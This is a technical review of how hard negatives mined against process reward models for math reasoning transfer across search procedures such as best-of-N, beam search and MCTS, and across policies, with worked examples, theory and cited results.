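# Transfer of Mined Hard Negatives Across Search Procedures and Policies

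## What is mined, by which search and from which model

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. The language model generates many candidate steps or whole solutions, and a search procedure keeps those with the highest scores. Because a PRM rates some wrong steps highly, the search also finds those steps. A hard negative is a wrong step or solution that the current PRM rates highly. Mining means deliberately collecting hard negatives by running a search against the PRM and checking the highest-scoring results. Developers can then retrain the PRM on the hard negatives.

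Mining runs one search procedure, with a given budget, on one language model. The retrained scorer may then have to work with a different search, or with a newer model whose wrong steps look different. Transfer means that the scorer makes fewer errors than before retraining when the search procedure, budget or model differs from the one used in mining.

### The scorer and the policy

The language model that writes the steps is the policy (some papers call it the generator or the solver). A partial solution, from the question up to some step, is a prefix. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the commonest kind of scorer as

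rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

where x is the question, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the raw output of a neural network, and σ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1. The score of step 5 therefore depends on steps 1 to 4 as well. Nothing in the input identifies the policy or the search that produced the prefix. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that the chance of reaching a right answer from a prefix depends on both, and they offer this as one reason why PRM scores tend to run too high.

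A short algebra problem from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, makes the differences between searches concrete. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A right solution in six steps runs:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
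5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

At step 5, a careless solver can easily multiply only the first term in the bracket and write 5x = 6x − 7. Step 6 then gives x = 7.

### Three families of search

Best-of-N is the simplest search. The policy writes N complete solutions independently, the scorer rates them, and the search returns the highest-rated one. With N = 8 and six steps per solution, the scorer receives 48 prefixes. Its scores don't affect what the policy writes, so the slip at step 5 appears at the policy's own rate. If the policy makes it in one solution in fifty, the chance that at least one of eight solutions contains it is about 15%.

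Beam search applies the scorer after every step. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) keep four prefixes and have the policy write six continuations of each, so the scorer ranks 24 candidates and the best four go forward. Suppose all four surviving prefixes end in 5x = 2(3x − 7). The policy now makes 24 attempts at the expansion, and the one-in-fifty slip appears in at least one of them about 38% of the time. If the scorer overrates a candidate with the slip, that candidate takes one of the four places, and six of the next 24 candidates continue from a false equation. A correct prefix dropped at step 5 never reaches step 6. The scorer's rankings therefore affect which prefixes it scores later, which never happens in best-of-N.

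Budgets for beam search vary a good deal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four prefixes and tries 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, for 16 to 48 candidates per step. The meaning of "beam width" varies too. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a beam width of 4 means four continuations of each kept prefix, so at a budget of 256 the search keeps 64 prefixes. Two papers that both report "a beam of 4" may therefore differ greatly in how strongly their searches optimize against the scorer.

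Tree search can go back to a prefix it passed over earlier. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of every prefix it has not yet extended and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree. If 5x = 6x − 7 has the highest score, the search continues from there. If the continuations then score lower than another prefix on the list, the search returns to that prefix.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats four moves:

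- Select: walk down from the question along prefixes with good average scores, with some allowance for prefixes the search has rarely visited.
- Expand: have the policy write several possible next steps (eight, in the version that Cinquin and colleagues test).
- Roll out: let the policy finish the solution from there.
- Back up: score the finished solution and add that score to the running average of every prefix on the path.

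In this version the scorer rates only finished solutions, so the line 5x = 6x − 7 gets no score of its own. If the completed solution that ends in x = 7 scores high, the average score at the false equation goes up, and the search returns to it and generates more endings.

Other tree searches do score unfinished solutions. Snell and colleagues use lookahead search, a beam search that generates up to k further steps from each candidate, scores the resulting prefix, and credits that score to the current step. They treat it as a special case of MCTS without the random exploration. The label "mined with MCTS" therefore does not identify what kind of prefix ended up in the training data unless the variant is also known.

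### From a high score to a training example

The mining loop has five stages:

1. Run a search against the current scorer on many questions.
2. Rank the output by score and keep the top.
3. Check which of the kept solutions or prefixes are wrong.
4. Find the first wrong step in each.
5. Add the results to the training data, retrain the scorer, and perhaps start again.

The loop goes back at least to Lightman and colleagues, who had human labellers mark the wrong-answer solutions that their current scorer rated highest. The errors they print are mundane. In one, the policy moves the linear terms of an equation to the left-hand side and combines them correctly but leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The scorer rated this step highly.

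For the algebra problem, the mined example is the prefix ending in 5x = 6x − 7, with steps 1 to 4 marked right and step 5 marked wrong. Step 6 is hard to label because x = 7 follows from the false equation. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) drop every step after the first error to avoid confusing the model in training.

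Stages 3 and 4 need a source of truth, and there are four in common use.

An **answer check** is a program that compares the final answer with the known one. It takes almost no compute, but it misses wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. For example, a solver who writes the denominator as 3x + 7 and later loses a minus sign still gets the correct answer, 14. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share had errors in the steps, more often on harder problems. They then tested scorers on such solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error in each solution. Every scorer from other groups caught fewer than half of them on average. An answer check discards these cases before mining starts, though they are among the errors that scorers overrate most. It also can't assess a prefix that beam search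 dropped at step 3, because that prefix has no final answer.

To produce human labels, a person reads each step and marks it positive, negative or neutral, which is expensive. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a data set of about 800,000 such labels.

**Rollout label.** A policy completes the solution several times from the prefix, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives an example in which two of three completions succeed, for a label of 0.67. A hard label reduces this to yes or no; *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which gets its step labels without human annotators, uses "has potential" and "no potential". Rollouts can also locate the first error by binary search. In the six-step solution with the slip, some completions from step 3 reach 14, so the error lies later.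 No completions from step 5 reach 14, but some from step 4 do, so the first error is in step 5. This takes three tests instead of six. The labels depend on which policy completes the solution, and a policy that corrects the slip will make a wrong step look right.

**Model judge.** A large language model reads the solution and gives a verdict on each step.

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on step labels from rollouts, a model judge and humans, and compared them on ProcessBench, where the F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. Rollout labels scored 40.1, the judge's labels 46.5 and human labels 56.5. Rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so their scores can be compared directly. The human labels covered a much smaller set of different solutions, which may explain some of their lead. The order reversed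 on best-of-8 accuracy, with 65.9 per cent for rollout labels, 65.3 for the judge's and 64.9 for human labels, though these gaps are small.

When the same group kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the position of the error, about 40% of the data remained. Mining probably makes such disagreements worse, because it selects cases that the scorer rates as right but that are labeled wrong, and some of those labels are incorrect.

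The term "hard negative" also has a looser use. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) creates hard negatives by placing a later step of the same solution too early, such as "x = 14" straight after step 2. Such a step is hard for a scorer to judge, but no search found it, and the scorer may never have rated it highly.

### How the scoring rule picks the wrong solutions

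Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so it has to combine the step scores. Three common rules are to take the last score, the lowest score, or the product of all the scores. Different rules can single out different wrong solutions. The scores below are invented.

| Solution | Step scores (invented) | Last | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, x = 14 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
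| Slip at step 5, x = 7 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.40, 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cross-multiplies the wrong way, x = 35/13 | 0.91 at all six steps | 0.91 | **0.91** | 0.57 |
| Misreads the denominator as 3x + 7, two long steps, x = −14 | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | **0.78** |

Each rule ranks a different wrong solution first. The last-score rule favours solutions whose final step scores well, even if the middle steps are bad. The minimum favours solutions in which no step scores especially low. The product favours short solutions, because each extra step multiplies the score by another number below 1. Lightman and colleagues note this slight bias in their own scorer.

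Another problem with the second row is that the mined example corrects the scorer at a step where it needed little correction. The scorer had already given the slip only 0.40. Its real mistake was giving the last line 0.95, and a loop that discards everything after the first error discards that line too.

In two published tests, the choice of rule made little difference to accuracy. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. With best-of-8 on 23 mathematics benchmarks, Cinquin and colleagues got 72.7% with the last score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the average and 72.0% with the product, differences too small to be significant. Only the maximum (68.8%) and the sum (67.6%) did clearly worse. Two rules can reach the same accuracy while failing on different solutions, and neither paper compares these failures,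 which are what matter for mining.

The rule matters more for scorers trained on rollout labels. Such a scorer estimates the chance of eventual success, so its last score already takes in the earlier steps, and Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying these estimates makes no sense. They found the last score significantly better for several such scorers, and the product or minimum better for scorers trained on human or judge labels. Snell and colleagues, whose scorer learned from rollouts, also did best with the last score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead uses the product for scorers trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued outputs. The minimum and the last score are the same when the lowest score falls on the final step, which happened in more than 40% of responses for four of the open scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined.

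Beam search involves a similar choice, since it can rank prefixes by the newest score or by a running total. These choices are part of the mining regime, the combination of search procedure, budget and policy that produced a set of hard negatives.

### A change of search, a change of policy, and the transfer table

A scorer can meet new errors because the search has changed or because the policy has, and the two cases call for different experiments. A stronger search can find solutions that the same policy rarely produces in ordinary sampling. Snell and colleagues found that search against their scorer produced some solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps and others that were only one or two steps long. A new policy can also make different kinds of errors under the same search. The same group trained a scorer on PRM800K, whose solutions came from OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that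 plain best-of-N easily exploited it when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the solutions. They suspected that differences between the two models' solutions were responsible, but did not isolate the cause.

A transfer table would separate the two changes, with a mining regime in each row and a test regime in each column. For each cell, a copy of the same initial scorer is retrained on the row's negatives, and the column's search is run against it. The quarter of the candidates that the retrained scorer ranks highest are then checked. Each wrong candidate is cut at its first wrong step, and duplicates are removed. The cell holds the false-positive rate in that pool, which is the share of those wrong steps that the scorer still accepts, say with a score above 0.5. The search has to run afresh for every cell, because a stored pool of old errors would only test whether the scorer had learned that pool.

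The numbers in the next table are invented and are not estimates of how real scorers behave. In this example, the scorer accepts 60% of such wrong steps in every column before any mining.

| Mined under | Tested under best-of-8 | Tested under a beam of 4 | Tested under MCTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-8 | 20% (invented) | 58% (invented) | 59% (invented) |
| Beam of 4 | 24% (invented) | 20% (invented) | 57% (invented) |
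| MCTS | 22% (invented) | 23% (invented) | 20% (invented) |

The diagonal shows whether mining lowered the rate under the same search that was used to mine. Negatives mined with MCTS transfer almost fully, since the rate falls almost as far under the other two searches as under MCTS itself. Negatives mined with best-of-8 barely transfer. Beam-search negatives lower the best-of-8 rate to 24%, but best-of-8 negatives leave the beam-search rate at 58%. A developer who mined and tested only with best-of-8 would see the rate fall from 60% to 20% and would not learn that it was still 58% under beam search.

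The false-positive rate is the right thing to put in the cells because it limits what search can achieve. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-N with a scorer that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. If a share p of the policy's solutions are right, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, then the chance of returning a right solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

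as N grows. With p = 0.5, an α of 0.6 caps it at about 63%, and an α of 0.2 at about 83%. Wrongly rejecting right solutions only means that the search needs more samples.

The second kind of error, rejecting correct steps, still needs its own table, because a scorer that rejected everything would score zero, the best possible result, in every cell of this one. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, the retraining method of Agrawal and colleagues cut the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

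For a change of policy, the rows and columns are policies and the search is held fixed. Crossing three searches with two policies gives six regimes and 36 cells, and only cells that differ in a single respect separate the effect of the search from that of the policy.

No published study appears to fill such a table for step scorers, even in the nine-cell form. Agrawal and colleagues come closest to filling a single row. They test one retrained scorer under best-of-N and beam search, with policies from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. But they built their negatives by moving steps around, so the row has no mining search to label it. For these tests, they report final-answer accuracy but not false-positive rates.

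## What theory says about errors one search finds and another misses

Nobody has filled in the transfer table, but theory gives some predictions for its cells. Transfer depends partly on how often each search reaches a given wrong solution, and the mathematics of this is fairly clear. It depends mostly on whether correcting the scorer on one wrong step also lowers its score for a different wrong step, and theory is much less helpful there.

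### Five overrated steps in a row

Suppose a wrong solution has five steps, the scorer overrates all of them, and the policy writes each one with probability 1/8 given the steps before it. A single sample produces this solution with probability (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768, so best-of-64 generates it about 0.2% of the time (64/32,768).

Step-level greedy search is beam search that keeps only one prefix. If it samples eight candidates per step, at least one of them is the overrated step with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸ = 0.656. The scorer ranks that candidate first, and the search continues from it. This has to happen five times for the search to end at the wrong solution, so the probability of that is 0.656⁵, or about 12%. The search generates 40 steps in total, compared with 320 for best-of-64. With 64 candidates per step, it also generates 320 steps, and it ends at the wrong solution with probability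 99.9%. Best-of-N would need about 4,260 complete solutions to reach even 12%.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the scorer always ranks the overrated step above the other candidates. The first assumption often fails for real errors. Once a solver has written 5x = 6x − 7, the line x = 7 follows naturally, so its probability is far above 1/8. If the first slip has probability 1/8 and each of the four later steps follows with probability 0.9, best-of-64 generates the whole chain 99.6% of the time. The second assumption matters less. With independent draws, if the scorer ranks the overrated step first only 80% of the time it appears, greedy search still reaches the wrong solution 4% of the time, twenty times the rate for best-of-64.

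The result also depends on how many unlikely steps the error needs:

| Overrated steps needed, each with probability 1/8 | Best-of-64 generates them all | Greedy search with 8 candidates follows them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.98% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 63.5% | 43.1% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 12.2% |

Best-of-64 is better than greedy search at finding one-step errors but worse at finding chains of three or more. Negatives mined with best-of-64 should therefore include most of the one-step errors that greedy search would later exploit, but almost none of the five-step chains.

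The sampled solutions may still include pieces of the chain. Among 64 of them, about eight contain the first overrated step. If mining selects one of these and the scorer learns to reject the step, greedy search never takes it. But mining keeps only the top-ranked solutions, and a solution with one overrated step and four ordinary bad ones probably ranks low. Whether mining finds the step therefore depends largely on how far down the ranking the developer checks.

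The same multiplication also helps step-level search reach rare right solutions, which is the reason to use it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a coverage coefficient, which is one divided by the probability that the policy writes the best solution. In the five-step example, the coefficient for a rare solution would be 8 per step and 8⁵ = 32,768 for the whole solution. Guarantees for best-of-N depend on the whole-solution coefficient, which can grow exponentially with length. The main search term in the paper's guarantee for a modified beam search depends on the coefficient for each token and grows only polynomially. This beam ranks prefixes by the policy's own likelihood and uses a reward model only on finished solutions, so the guarantee does not extend to a beam guided by a PRM. The reach of a PRM-guided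 beam still grows in the same way, whether the PRM favours right steps or wrong ones.

### Noisy scores

A scorer that always falls for the same step is an extreme case. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model a scorer whose errors are partly random. They write the score of a prefix τ as

V̂(τ) = V(τ) + β(τ) + ε(τ)

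where V is the true value, β is a bias of limited size that depends on the prefix, and ε is noise. The noise is independent for each candidate and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The limit on the bias and the value of σ never increase with depth, since early steps are harder to judge than late ones.

They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it still reaches the right answer. Suppose the candidates at some step include m viable prefixes and k non-viable ones, with at least one of each. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before the noise comes in. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any number λ,

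P(greedy search picks a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ᵐ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵏ]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof sets a cutoff λ above the best noise-free score among the viable prefixes. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable prefix scores below the cutoff. The second is a lower bound on the chance that at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. If both happen, the top score belongs to a non-viable prefix. The two chances multiply because the noise terms are independent. The inequality holds for every λ, so one can choose the λ that gives the largest bound.

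With eight candidates and Γ equal to σ, the bound is about 6% when four candidates are viable, 17% when two are, and 35% when only one is. The scorer is equally noisy in all three cases. Joo and Klabjan conclude that scorer noise is much more dangerous under a weak policy, which supplies fewer viable prefixes and more chances for a bad one to score well by chance. For the transfer table, this means a scorer can select more wrong steps after a change of policy even if the new policy makes no new kinds of errors.

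The losses also compound with depth, because a greedy search that has dropped every viable prefix cannot recover one. If two of the eight candidates at each step were viable, the chance of still having a viable prefix after five steps would be at most 38%.

The same framework covers beam search. With a budget of N candidates, the search keeps w prefixes and writes N/w continuations of each. Setting w = N gives best-of-N, since every prefix gets one continuation and the search discards nothing before the end, while w = 1 gives greedy search. For widths in between, the search fails at a step only when at least w non-viable prefixes outscore all the viable ones, leaving no viable prefix in the beam. The second factor in the bound becomes the chance that at least w of the k non-viable prefixes get above the cutoff. In the case with two viable candidates out of eight, keeping four prefixes instead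 of one lowers the bound from 17% to about 1%.

That protection relies on independent noise. In the algebra problem, six continuations of the same prefix all contain its false line, 5x = 6x − 7. If the scorer misjudges that line, it may well misjudge all six continuations, so the errors are not independent. Joo and Klabjan recognise that similar prefixes can share errors and handle this with a separate model.

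The equation splits error into bias β and noise ε, and only the bias can transfer. Noise that is independent for every prefix has no pattern to learn, so retraining on a thousand mined prefixes would give the scorer no information about the noise on the next one, whichever search produced it. The theorem shows how search amplifies errors, but memorising hard negatives cannot remove the random errors it describes.

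### How many candidates a scorer can handle

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use a simpler model to estimate when extra candidates start to do harm. There is one right candidate and n − 1 wrong ones, the right one is better by a true quality gap Δ, and each score carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The right candidate gets one draw of noise. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the largest of n − 1 draws, which for large n averages about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Once this bonus exceeds Δ, a wrong candidate tends to win. The largest useful pool is therefore

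n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

A gap of one σ supports two or three candidates, a gap of 2σ about eight, and a gap of 3σ about 91. A developer who mines with best-of-8 until errors become rare could stop when the scorer reaches a gap of 2.2σ, which supports about 12 candidates. By this criterion, the scorer is good enough for best-of-8 but not for a beam search with 24 candidates per step.

Dalal and colleagues treat the threshold n̂ as a lower limit on the safe pool size for two reasons. As in the other model, a beam drops the right candidate only when enough wrong ones outscore it to fill the beam. Real pools also often contain several right candidates.

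They tested the idea with three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark that covers ten subjects. Beam widths ran from 1 to 4, with 16 candidates per step at width 4. One set of searches scored text by perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the policy. At width 4, accuracy was flat for one policy and 5.4 and 3.9 points lower for the other two. With a PRM from the Math-Shepherd project, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The direction of these results fits the theory, but with the PRM all three policies did best at width 4, the widest beam tested, so the results don't show whether accuracy eventually declines as predicted.

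### What backtracking can repair

Neither of these models lets the search return to an earlier prefix, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies one that does. The true value of a prefix is the average final reward when the policy completes it, and the scorer's estimate may be off by a factor of up to 1 + ε in either direction. The goal is to sample solutions in proportion to their probability under the policy times their reward, rather than to find the solution with the highest score.

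A simple example shows how small errors add up without backtracking. A policy writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The scorer overrates every acceptable string that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε and is otherwise exact. If the search picks each letter with probability proportional to policy probability times score, it picks a slightly too often at every position. Over H letters, the output drifts from the target distribution by an amount of order ε√H, up to the maximum possible. A 10% error is minor over five letters but serious over a hundred.

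Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk instead. From the current prefix, it can either add a step, with weight equal to the policy's probability for that step times the new prefix's score, or delete the last step, with weight equal to the current prefix's score. Half the time it stays put, for technical reasons. An inflated score thus makes the walk more likely both to enter a prefix and to back out of it, and in the long run these effects cancel.

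Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, if the factor 1 + ε holds for every prefix and an exact check exists for finished solutions, the distribution of finished outputs comes arbitrarily close to the target. The number of moves grows as H²(1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk often stops on an unfinished prefix and must restart, which brings the total to about H³ for a fixed ε.

This is encouraging when the scorer overrates a prefix mildly, but it overrates hard negatives by much more. Suppose the policy recovers from 5x = 6x − 7 once in a hundred attempts and the scorer gives the line 0.9. The score is too high by a factor of 90, and 90⁴ is about 66 million. A second theorem requires only a limit on the average error, to which an overrated prefix adds little if the policy rarely writes it. This theorem also doesn't need the exact check, but its guarantee is weaker, namely that most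 good solutions keep a reasonable share of their proper probability.

The cancellation is specific to this random walk. Greedy best-first search can also backtrack, but it always moves to the highest-scoring prefix on its list, so an inflated score draws the search in without also helping it leave. This theory therefore gives no reason to expect better results in the tree-search column of a transfer table than in the beam-search column merely because tree search can backtrack.

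### A better policy can hide a worse scorer

The best-of-N ceiling of Agrawal and colleagues, p/(p + (1 − p)α), depends on the policy's share of correct solutions, p, and the scorer's false-positive rate, α.

A policy with p = 0.3 and a scorer with α = 0.2 have an accuracy ceiling of 68%. If a stronger policy has p = 0.6 and the same scorer accepts 40% of its wrong solutions, the ceiling rises to 79% even though the false-positive rate has doubled. If α had stayed at 0.2, the ceiling would have been 88%. A developer who looked only at final accuracy would call this a successful transfer, so a test of transfer across policies has to report false positives as well.

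The theorem does not cover beam search, and it treats the two kinds of error one at a time. False rejections are harmless in the long run only if the scorer accepts no wrong solutions at all. If it makes both kinds of error and rejects a share ρ of right solutions, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of

p(1 − ρ) / (p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, rejecting a fifth of the right solutions lowers the ceiling from 68% to 63%. Retraining on hard negatives can make a scorer stricter in general, so a higher ρ may offset some of the gain from a lower α.

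### The case for mining with the search one will use

A much older result from imitation learning supports mining with the same search that will run in deployment. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that copies an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, its extra loss in the worst case is of order T²ε, rather than Tε, because one mistake can take it into states that the expert never visited and the training data doesn't cover. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 4 and Tε is 0.2.

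Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the current learner and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain on everything and repeat.

Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single learner of the chosen type could have achieved over the states from all N rounds. Given a suitable loss function, enough data per round and roughly T rounds, at least one learner in the sequence has an average error of at most ε_N + O(1/T) on the states it visits itself. Its total extra cost is then at most uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the total extra cost grows at most linearly with T. Otherwise u may be as large as T, and the advantage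 disappears because the bound then grows with T².

Ross and colleagues prove this for policies, so it applies to scorers only by analogy. The person or program that checks the steps corresponds to the expert. In beam search, the scorer and the selection rule together decide which prefixes to extend, whereas in best-of-N the scorer has no influence on this. Training on best-of-N negatives and deploying with beam search therefore resembles training a learner on the states an expert visits and then letting the learner choose its own actions. The DAgger approach would be to mine with beam search, mine again after each retraining, and keep the old negatives.

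I would not lean on the analogy too hard.

The analogy is limited because DAgger controls average error, while search seeks out the largest errors. A scorer that badly misjudges one prefix in a thousand has a low average error, but a search that scores ten thousand prefixes will probably encounter a misjudged one. DAgger's expert is also always right, whereas the rollouts and model judges that label mined steps can be wrong. The T²ε result is a worst case, so it shows that training on the wrong states can fail badly, not that it usually does.

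### When a few negatives might be enough

Negatives mined with one search may help under another if both searches exploit the same weakness in the scorer. Suppose the scorer never checks the second term when a solver multiplies out a bracket. Best-of-N finds 5x = 6x − 7, beam search finds the same mistake deep inside a longer solution, and tree search finds it somewhere else. The prefixes differ, but a few negatives from any one search could train the scorer to check the second term, which would help under all three. That training could also break the five-step chain at its first step, even if mining never found the whole chain.

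Joo and Klabjan's second model formalizes this idea by assuming that the scorer makes similar errors on prefixes with similar internal representations. Similarity is a number s between 0 and 1, and a constant B limits both the size of the errors and how abruptly they can change from one prefix to another. If retraining brings the error on one prefix to zero and the same limit B still holds, the error on another prefix with similarity s to the first can be at most B√(1 − s²). This bound is 14% of B at a similarity of 0.99, 44% at 0.9, and 87% at 0.5.

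So one negative guarantees much only for its close neighbours. Many varied negatives that share a weakness would cover more. On this model, transfer from best-of-N to beam search depends on whether the errors beam search finds are close to those best-of-N has found. A bracket slip late in a long solution might be close, but the repetitive, nearly empty steps that Snell and colleagues saw under strong search probably aren't, if ordinary samples contain nothing like them.

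Joo and Klabjan call their assumption a reasonable local approximation for scorers built on transformers, the standard architecture of language models. They do not compare the errors that different searches find. Without any retraining, one could run best-of-N and beam search with the same policy and scorer, collect the overrated wrong steps from each, and measure how similar their representations are. This would show whether the errors are similar enough for this argument for transfer to apply, but not whether transfer happens.

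### Changing the search instead of the scorer

If similar prefixes share errors, a search can also protect itself by not keeping too many similar prefixes. This is the idea behind maximin search, which Joo and Klabjan propose as an alternative to retraining. Ordinary beam search keeps the prefixes with the highest total score. Maximin search keeps the set that maximises

(sum of scores) − B√(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set)

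where the pairs include each prefix with itself and count both orders. Four practically identical prefixes have a similarity sum of 16 and a penalty of 4B. Four unrelated ones have a sum of 4 and a penalty of 2B. Under the smoothness assumption, the penalty is exactly the largest total error that the scorer could be making on the set, so the search picks the set with the best worst case. An approximate algorithm does the selection and adds about 0.3% to the running time at the smaller of two budgets.

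Joo and Klabjan tested it with two small policies, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and one fixed 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They used four mathematics benchmarks and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates, for a total of 16 settings. They report average gains of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the best result in 14 of the 16 settings.

The reported gains are relative, not percentage points, and four of the 14 best results are ties. Average gains calculated from the published benchmark scores are also smaller than reported, ranging from 3% to 28% depending on the policy and budget. Much of that gain comes from AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, where one rise from 8.9% to 16.7% means about two more problems solved. For one AIME'24 setting, the text reports a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, but the table lists 7.8% and 8.9%. Results are steadier on MATH-500, which has 500 problems,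 with gains of 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

A more direct test added noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Ordinary beam search had a relative accuracy loss of 12.7%, compared with 1.4% for maximin search. This supports the claim that spreading out the beam makes it less sensitive to scoring errors, but the noise was independent for each prefix, and the penalty is meant for errors that similar prefixes share.

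Maximin search works with an unchanged scorer, and a developer could combine it with mining, though the experiments do not test this. Mining with maximin search would be another regime, because a beam that avoids near-duplicates carries different prefixes forward. A scorer retrained on negatives from ordinary beam search would again have to transfer to maximin search.

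## One fixed scorer under several search procedures

Maximin search changes the search procedure but keeps the scorer fixed. Several studies do the same with more familiar procedures, replacing best-of-N with beam search or tree search while keeping the same policy and trained scorer. Any difference in results then comes from the search, including how it makes its final choice.

This design can show that a scorer is good enough for one search but not for another, though not whether negatives mined under one search would protect the scorer under another. For example, the policy writes the bracket slip one time in fifty. If any search that generates the slip ends up returning it, best-of-8 fails on about 15% of such problems, and a beam search that generates 24 candidates at that step fails on about 38%. If the slip is the scorer's only weakness, retraining on best-of-8 negatives could bring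 both figures to zero. But the same failure rates before retraining could also occur if the extra 23 points came from some other error that best-of-8 never generates, and then the same retraining may leave those failures in place.

### Best-of-8 against beam and tree search

Cinquin and colleagues ran their comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. Their policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and their scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from the same family. The accuracies below are averages over the 23 sets, with each set counted equally.

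| Search | Mean accuracy | p-value against best-of-8 | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | – | 1.0 |
| Beam of 4, running total | 71.9% | 0.189 | 2.6 |
| Beam of 4, newest score | 71.8% | 0.126 | 2.5 |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.043 | 0.7 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 0.039 | 2.3 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 0.987 | 10.9 |
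| Greedy best-first | 46.0% | below 0.001 | 8.0 |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods on each problem set by size and checks whether the gains balance the losses. One very large difference counts only as the highest rank, so MCTS can trail best-of-8 by 1.5 points on average and still have a p-value close to 1. On MMLU-STEM, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. The low score on MMLU-STEM may reflect a fault in that run rather than a weakness of MCTS.

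The evidence against greedy search is weak. Cinquin and colleagues compared 15 methods with best-of-8, and p-values of 0.043 and 0.039 would not be significant after correcting for that many tests. Increasing the candidates from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens and did not raise accuracy.

Beam search and best-of-8 may fail on different questions, even though the difference between them was not significant. On one set of questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, best-of-8 got 75.8% and the running-total beam got 63.8%. On AIME'24, the beam got 30.0% and best-of-8 got 16.7%, a difference of four problems out of 30. The study did not compare the two methods' individual errors.

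Greedy best-first search did badly mainly because it often failed to finish. It reached a final answer only 52.7% of the time, despite generating eight times as many tokens as best-of-8. It may have kept going back to extend early prefixes because the scorer rated them higher than later ones. A version meant to favour deeper prefixes finished 57.1% of the time and got 48.1% right. (The formula that Cinquin and colleagues print for it, the score times the maximum depth minus the current depth, would favour shallow ones.) Because so many searches didn't finish, the 46.0% result is weak evidence of how many wrong steps the scorer accepts.

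At least one of the policy's eight samples was correct on an average of 79.8% of problems. Best-of-8 therefore lost about 7 points by ranking a wrong answer above a correct one, and best-of-8 mining would collect these errors.

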